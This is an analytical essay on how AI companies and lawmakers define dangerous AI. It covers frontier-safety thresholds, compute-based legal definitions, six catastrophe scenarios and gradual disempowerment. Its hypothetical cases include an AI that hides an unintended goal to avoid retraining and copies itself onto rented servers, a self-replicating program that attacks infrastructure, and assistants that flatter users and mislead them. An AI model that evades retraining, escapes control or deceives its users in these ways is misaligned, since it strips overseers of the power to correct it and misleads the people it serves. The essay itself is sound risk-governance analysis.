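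The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for research. Models meet it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means for progress to be twice as fast. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and also become three times as efficient, the combined annual gain is ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

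*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold test for AI research comes too late, because seven months at that pace would produce 35 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the company had to act. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models precisely and that no outside evaluators checked this category for GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

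These criticisms of the speed test are fair. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could apply earlier, but it is even harder to measure. Anthropic's policy has an advantage because it applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling, so Anthropic does not have to wait for the full effect.

### Abilities instead of an AGI line

Terrorism is the clearest reason to watch for particular abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep "weaponizable" AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. They worry about AI as capable as an expert virologist or hacker. Such a system could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid even if it was bad at most other work. A government that waited for AGI before restricting access could act too late, and it could also restrict a broadly capable system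 that added little to what terrorists can already do.

The same holds for some of the weapons they think could upset the balance between nuclear powers. One is a "transparent ocean", in which AI locates submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The AI would need great skill at interpreting sensor data, but not a human range of abilities.

They keep the concept of superintelligence for rivalry between states, because they expect such a system to speed up all military innovation at once. Using different concepts for different threats is reasonable, since terrorists need only one weapon that works, while a state that wants lasting dominance must overcome whatever its rivals invent next.

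### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI's thresholds had a serious test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had these abilities.

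By 1 September OpenAI had the proof, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in a browser component. Astra did far better than the company's previous model, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

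Two days later, OpenAI released the same model with a different label, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Checking whether an "AGI era" has begun requires first choosing a definition of AGI, whereas the claim about cyber attacks rests on particular attacks that other experts could examine. The cyber claim also affected the release, since only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

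But the threshold left much room for judgment. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several safety experts thought the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical level already, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI had rated all its models before Astra no higher than High. The dispute is hard to settle because the threshold refers to "many" systems that are "hardened", and the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened".

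The company also decides whether its own models qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document about its legal duties, describes such decisions as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the rules after Astra neared the threshold. A company may well learn something from the first real use of a rule, but it also has a commercial reason to loosen a rule that delays its best product.

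Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these lead to an assessment and suitable safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Lower levels give a company time to prepare, so the exact moment when it declares a model critical matters less.

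### Dangers that a list misses

A list of dangerous abilities can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI makes this explicit in the five criteria that a risk must meet before the company sets thresholds for it:

- Someone can identify a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
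- The harm was not already possible in the same form without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or people would have no feasible way to remedy it.

The first criterion excludes unforeseen dangers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such dangers, and end their list of possible superweapons with "unknown unknowns". The requirement for a test also excludes some foreseen dangers. For example, OpenAI does not yet set thresholds for AI that can survive, copy itself and acquire resources without help, and puts this ability in a separate category for further research.

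Persuasion has a similar status. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So of the three abilities that might make AI prepotent, only technological autonomy closely matches a threshold at which OpenAI would halt development.

Companies can reply that a threshold nobody can measure would give a false sense of security, and that they can add new thresholds as tests improve. OpenAI has already done this for AI research, which was once part of a broader category called "model autonomy". This is a good answer for dangers that emerge slowly enough to study, but it does little to address unexpected ones.

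Abilities can also be more dangerous in combination. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might escape the controls on its activity. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk on the list.

The combination may involve more than one company. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns from it and becomes prepotent. Each group might have tested its own work and found nothing alarming.

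Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of abilities grows. Ten abilities form 45 pairs, which a large team could probably examine. A hundred abilities form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem with a threshold that depends on how an AI is used as well as what it can do. The threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving people, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. The same model might meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with its successors, but not in a school, so an evaluator would need to consider where it is used as well as its test scores.

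### Three ways to define a frontier model

Company frameworks are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. A law has to specify which models it covers, and "frontier model" can mean at least three things.

The simplest definition uses the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

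The Californian figure includes later training and modifications as well as the original run. But as Cavello and colleagues point out, the law may not cover smaller models that learned from a larger one, groups of small models that work together, or specialised models with foreseeable dangers. The law applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a theorem prover that could break the world's encryption would probably fall outside it, however much computation its training took.

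A definition by relative ability would cover any model that matches or exceeds the best ones available. It would keep up with progress without new legislation, but a model could leave the category because better ones are released. It would also cover the best available model even if that model were harmless.

The remaining approach is to name the dangerous abilities. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, singled out large, broadly capable models that performed at a high level on tasks posing serious security risks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The tasks included designing weapons, sophisticated hacking and evading human control. According to Cavello and colleagues, a model could qualify even if its developer had tried to prevent misuse. But a developer can test for these abilities only once the model exists, whereas it can estimate the computation used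 in training beforehand.

The American government therefore considered both a model's abilities and the computation used to train it. Its proposed reporting rules set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

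OpenAI uses both approaches. Its governance framework covers the models that the Californian and European laws define partly by computation, and counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses no legal computing threshold and reserves "severe" for much larger harms, so OpenAI could class a model's risk as severe under one framework but not the other.

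### A dangerous model below the line

Falling training costs affect each definition differently. Suppose the first model able to help novices make a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which puts it above both legal lines. Suppose also that training becomes three times as efficient every year, the rate that Anthropic uses in its hypothetical example. Other developers could then reach the same ability with a third as much computation each year:

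| Years after the first model | Operations needed | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? | Among the most capable models? | Able to help make the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |

Within a year, a new model with this ability falls outside the Californian definition. After three years, it also falls outside the European presumption, although the Commission could still designate it if officials knew what it could do. A definition based on relative ability also fails to cover it, because the leading models have improved, so only the definition that names the ability still applies.

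The number of people who can afford to train the model also grows. If the first training run cost $100 million, training a model with the same ability three years later would cost less than $4 million, even if computation became no cheaper.

Lawmakers could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions. The US government did the opposite with export controls on computers, repeatedly raising the limit. A falling threshold would also cover more developers each year, including universities and small companies that SB 53's sponsor wanted to leave alone. If lawmakers raised the threshold to spare them, more of the dangerous models would fall outside the law.

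In this example, a fixed threshold covers the first dangerous model. The computation needed to build such a model must halve before anyone can build one below California's line, which takes between seven and eight months at this rate. If the developer tests the first model and reports the results, governments and companies have those months to prepare. They could repair many software flaws in that time, but they might not be able to develop and produce a vaccine against a new pathogen.

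## Which concept covers which risk

Each concept of dangerous AI misses different risks, so a fair comparison has to test them all on the same cases. The first five of the six cases here are catastrophes, and the sixth, in which nothing goes wrong, tests for false alarms.

- *The takeover.* A company uses an AI system to plan its research. The system is better than any human at hacking and strategy, and ordinary at most other work. Training has given it a goal that nobody intended. It works out that staff would retrain it if they knew, copies itself to rented servers, and within two years controls so much money and machinery that nobody can remove it.
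- *The pathogen.* Six people use a program that can only design viruses. They build one and release it, and 200 million people die.
- *The handover.* Over 25 years, firms, ministries and courts replace people with specialised AI that does what its owners ask. No system seeks power. Elections continue, but by the end no vote, strike or boycott changes anything important.
- *The permanent regime.* A ruling party uses AI to read every message and follow every face. It arrests organisers before they can meet, and exports the system to allies until no free country is left.
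- *The fast copier.* A program about as clever as a mediocre technician copies itself onto industrial controllers that share a flaw. In two days it shuts down power and water on three continents. Engineers may or may not restore supply before society breaks down.
- *The harmless boom.* Specialised AI services run laboratories and factories under human direction. World growth rises from 3% to 30% a year, most people share in the gains, and nobody loses control of anything.

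A concept *misses* a catastrophe if its definition never fits the AI involved, however much people know about it. It is *late* if the definition fits but people can establish this only when they can no longer do much about the catastrophe. If a concept is late, people can look for an earlier sign of what it describes, but if it misses the catastrophe, they need another concept.

The verdicts below use Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. AGI here has to be a single system, and critical capabilities are the kind that AI companies set thresholds for.

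| Case | Transformative AI | Superintelligence | AGI | APS system | Prepotent AI | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Late | Misses | Depends | In time | Late | In time |
| Pathogen | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | In time |
| Handover | Late | Misses | Depends | Misses | Late | Misses |
| Permanent regime | Late | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Depends |
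| Fast copier | Late or misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Depends | Depends |
| Harmless boom | False alarm | Depends | Depends | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

Transformative AI fits more of the catastrophes than any other concept, but it always applies late. Critical capabilities give the most timely warnings, though only two of those warnings are clear. Adding up the cells would be a mistake because the cases are not equally likely. Someone who thinks a takeover is far more likely than the other cases has good reason to care mainly about the top row.

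### The disputed verdicts

The verdicts in the superintelligence column look harsh because the planner in the takeover scenario is fairly weak. Swoboda and colleagues note that stories about AI with misaligned goals typically assume AGI or even superintelligence. If the planner were superhuman at nearly everything, the concept of superintelligence would fit. But if Carlsmith is right that a few superhuman skills are enough for a takeover, an inspector who waits for superintelligence may wait too long. The AGI verdict depends on whether "ordinary at most other work" means the level of a typical person or of a well-educated one.

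The concept of critical capabilities works most clearly in the pathogen case. Swoboda and colleagues cite Urbina and colleagues, who in 2022 repurposed an AI system for designing medicines. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Turning those designs into weapons would take much more work, but nobody watching for AGI would have had a reason to examine that system. The company frameworks could also miss such systems because they cover only the companies' own models. A small laboratory's virus-design program could have the critical capability without anyone being obliged to test it.

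The pathogen case falls outside the concept of transformative AI only because the death toll is too low. The virus kills about 2% of the world's population, far below Muehlhauser's rough 15% threshold for a reverse industrial revolution. If it killed 1.5 billion people, the concept would apply, but only after those deaths had occurred.

The concept of prepotent AI is built around humanity's loss of control, so it does not cover the permanent regime, whose rulers could still stop the change by switching off their cameras. Everyone else, however, is as helpless as they would be under a machine.

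The concept of critical capabilities would cover the regime if surveillance were listed as one, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for surveillance. Adding one would be difficult, because testing the software would not show who was going to buy it.

The fast copier is prepotent if and only if engineers cannot recover from it. Hacking thresholds might cover it, but a program that exploits one shared flaw could score badly on a general hacking test. Luuk would look at permissions instead of intelligence. In his simulations of digital work, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the 100 possible advances also needed slow outside authorisation. Requiring authorisation for changes to a power grid's controllers could stop a stupid program as well as a clever one, if the program cannot get round the check.

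The alarms in the harmless boom look false only in hindsight. Automated AI research would cross company thresholds, and nobody could know beforehand that the boom would end well. It might even end well because of the safeguards. Still, a false alarm is expensive. If a warning delayed the boom by a year, world output would afterwards be about a fifth lower than without the delay.

### Gradual disempowerment

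The handover is the hardest case for most of these concepts, and many people doubt that it is a risk at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it is a risk. A commentary, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes their core claims and largely agrees with them.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a population able and willing to work. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to make sure that citizens were represented.

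Losses in one area then speed up losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Eventually people may be unable to command resources, influence decisions or perhaps even feed themselves. As the commentary points out, this can happen without any AI disobeying, revolting or conspiring. Training each system to follow its owner's intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

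The APS concept does not cover the handover. Some of the systems that run companies might well plan and understand power, but they do as they are told, and Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Tests for AGI could also miss the handover if evaluators examined each specialised system separately. Critch and Krueger count a whole collection of systems as one AI, so their concept covers the handover once people can no longer reverse it. They list economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" separately, as hazardous social conditions.

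*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose the practical ability to shape, challenge and revise important decisions, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Delegating a decision to AI therefore need not be a step towards disaster. For example, a city that lets AI time its traffic lights meets neither condition as long as the council can change the system.

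The word "permanently" makes the definition precise but hard to apply in time. The commentary on Kulveit and colleagues quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but extinction only after 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. On that view, the world could still look survivable for a decade or more after it had stopped being so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline before they have ceded authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly.

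*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests looking for risk at an earlier stage. Workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their output drifts from what people value, important work could become misaligned long before anyone loses a vote. The study also cautions that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem, so counting how often people take its advice would prove little.

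### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that many of these pressures exist but doubts that they would leave everyone without power. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the people who owned the machines. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax the proceeds. The likely result would be a small, extremely powerful elite. The notes estimate that everybody losing power, even though AI follows instructions, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

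If this is right, the handover becomes more like the permanent regime, and the concept of prepotent AI no longer covers it, because a few people could still reverse the change.

Defenders of the paper reply that legal ownership is not the same as control. They point to Britain, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. The example shows that a ruler can keep formal power without real control. But it is only half convincing, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which resembles an ordinary takeover more than a gradual, quiet loss of control.

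Competition is a better argument for the paper. Suppose two equally large firms use obedient AI, and one insists that people check every major decision. If checking cuts its growth from 10% a year to 8%, it will have 37% of their combined business after 30 years. If checking cuts its growth from 30% to 15%, its share will fall to about 2.5%. So the danger depends heavily on how much human oversight slows growth, which nobody has measured for AI of this kind. Even if the faster firm dominates, its owners might keep the profits and the right to change its goals.

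They would also have AI advisers to warn them. The notes' answer to this point is a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more. People who want the truth can still buy it, but they are a shrinking minority. The scenario is coherent, but it relies on AI that misleads its users, which many people would call misaligned.

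Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and people will understand it better once it begins. This is a fair reason to work on sudden dangers first, but it assumes that people will notice the problem while they still have influence. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that for decisions people can reverse. The dispute is over an irreversible handover to AI that governs well, which some people would welcome and others would consider a catastrophe.

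Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow things down, such as workers' resistance. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so Jedlička expects paths to diverge instead of leading to one global result. He thinks serious conflict could begin before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they expect.

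This is a good reason to doubt that the slide will be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect it to end well. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the handover removes that need. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is hardest to prove.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

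Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have destroyed trust, governments watch their citizens constantly, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens. Then an AI-driven attack cuts power to three continents. Markets crash, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a world that could keep running smoothly without serving people.

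Her story combines several of the six cases, which shows a limit of testing concepts on one case at a time. The attack on the grid is much like the fast copier's. The society she describes collapses, but one with working institutions might restore power in weeks. Nobody could tell which outcome would follow by inspecting the program, so anyone using a concept based only on what an AI system can do will sometimes get the wrong answer.

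Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but because the world economy recovered, the example doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

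Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh wants bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She acknowledges that finding reliable early warning signals is still an open problem. The example of financial regulators is also discouraging, since most of them failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

### One broad term or several narrow ones

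Kasirzadeh uses the accumulative view to argue for a unifying framework. She says that separate lists of social, catastrophic and existential risks create a "risk fragmentation problem", in which dangers build up in the gaps between the lists. Chin describes one such gap. AI companies typically base their tests of dangerous capabilities on weapons, cyber attacks and sudden loss of control. These tests don't cover gradual loss of control, which is a separate category.

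A broad term such as "transformative AI" helps people remember neglected paths because it doesn't specify how the change will come about. It also lets people who disagree about the mechanism work together. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about extinction differ from Timnit Gebru's worries about the ethics of present systems, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, Hinton and Gebru may be studying different stages of the same process.

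Supporters of narrow terms reply that officials need to know what to test and whom to regulate. Chin matches different features of a risk with different measures. Companies can check customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse, whereas harm from many interacting agents calls for mapping how the agents affect one another. An official told only to prevent dangerous transformative AI would not know whether to inspect a virus-design company or a government ministry.

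A broad term can also hide disagreement about what people fear. Someone who fears a takeover may want a few heavily guarded laboratories under government control. Someone who fears a permanent regime may regard those laboratories as the most dangerous thing a government could own. Both could sign a statement about the risks of transformative AI, and a survey would count them as allies. Their disagreement would only show when a legislature had to decide who should control the technology. Vague words for the size of a risk make this worse. Swoboda and colleagues find that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

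The best reply in support of the broad term is that people can agree on some useful steps before they agree on what they fear most. Outside testing, reporting of serious incidents and a reliable way to shut systems down would help in several of the six cases. Kasirzadeh also thinks that central oversight of the most advanced AI can coexist with many separate monitors. The reply works for inexpensive measures, but it is weaker for the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and spreading it widely, where a step that reduces one danger may increase another.

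Supporters of narrow terms also have a good answer about neglected paths, which is that people can name them. "Gradual disempowerment" describes a particular process that researchers can now dispute and try to measure, which the term "transformative AI" never described. But Kulveit and colleagues could name that process only because they looked beyond the dangers already on the list.

More names also make it easier to count the same danger twice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of understanding misaligned AI and concentrated power, with little risk of its own. Suppose someone gives each of the three a 10% chance and treats them as mutually exclusive, for a total of 30%. If gradual disempowerment is only a slow route to the other two, and their estimates already include it, the total is 20%.
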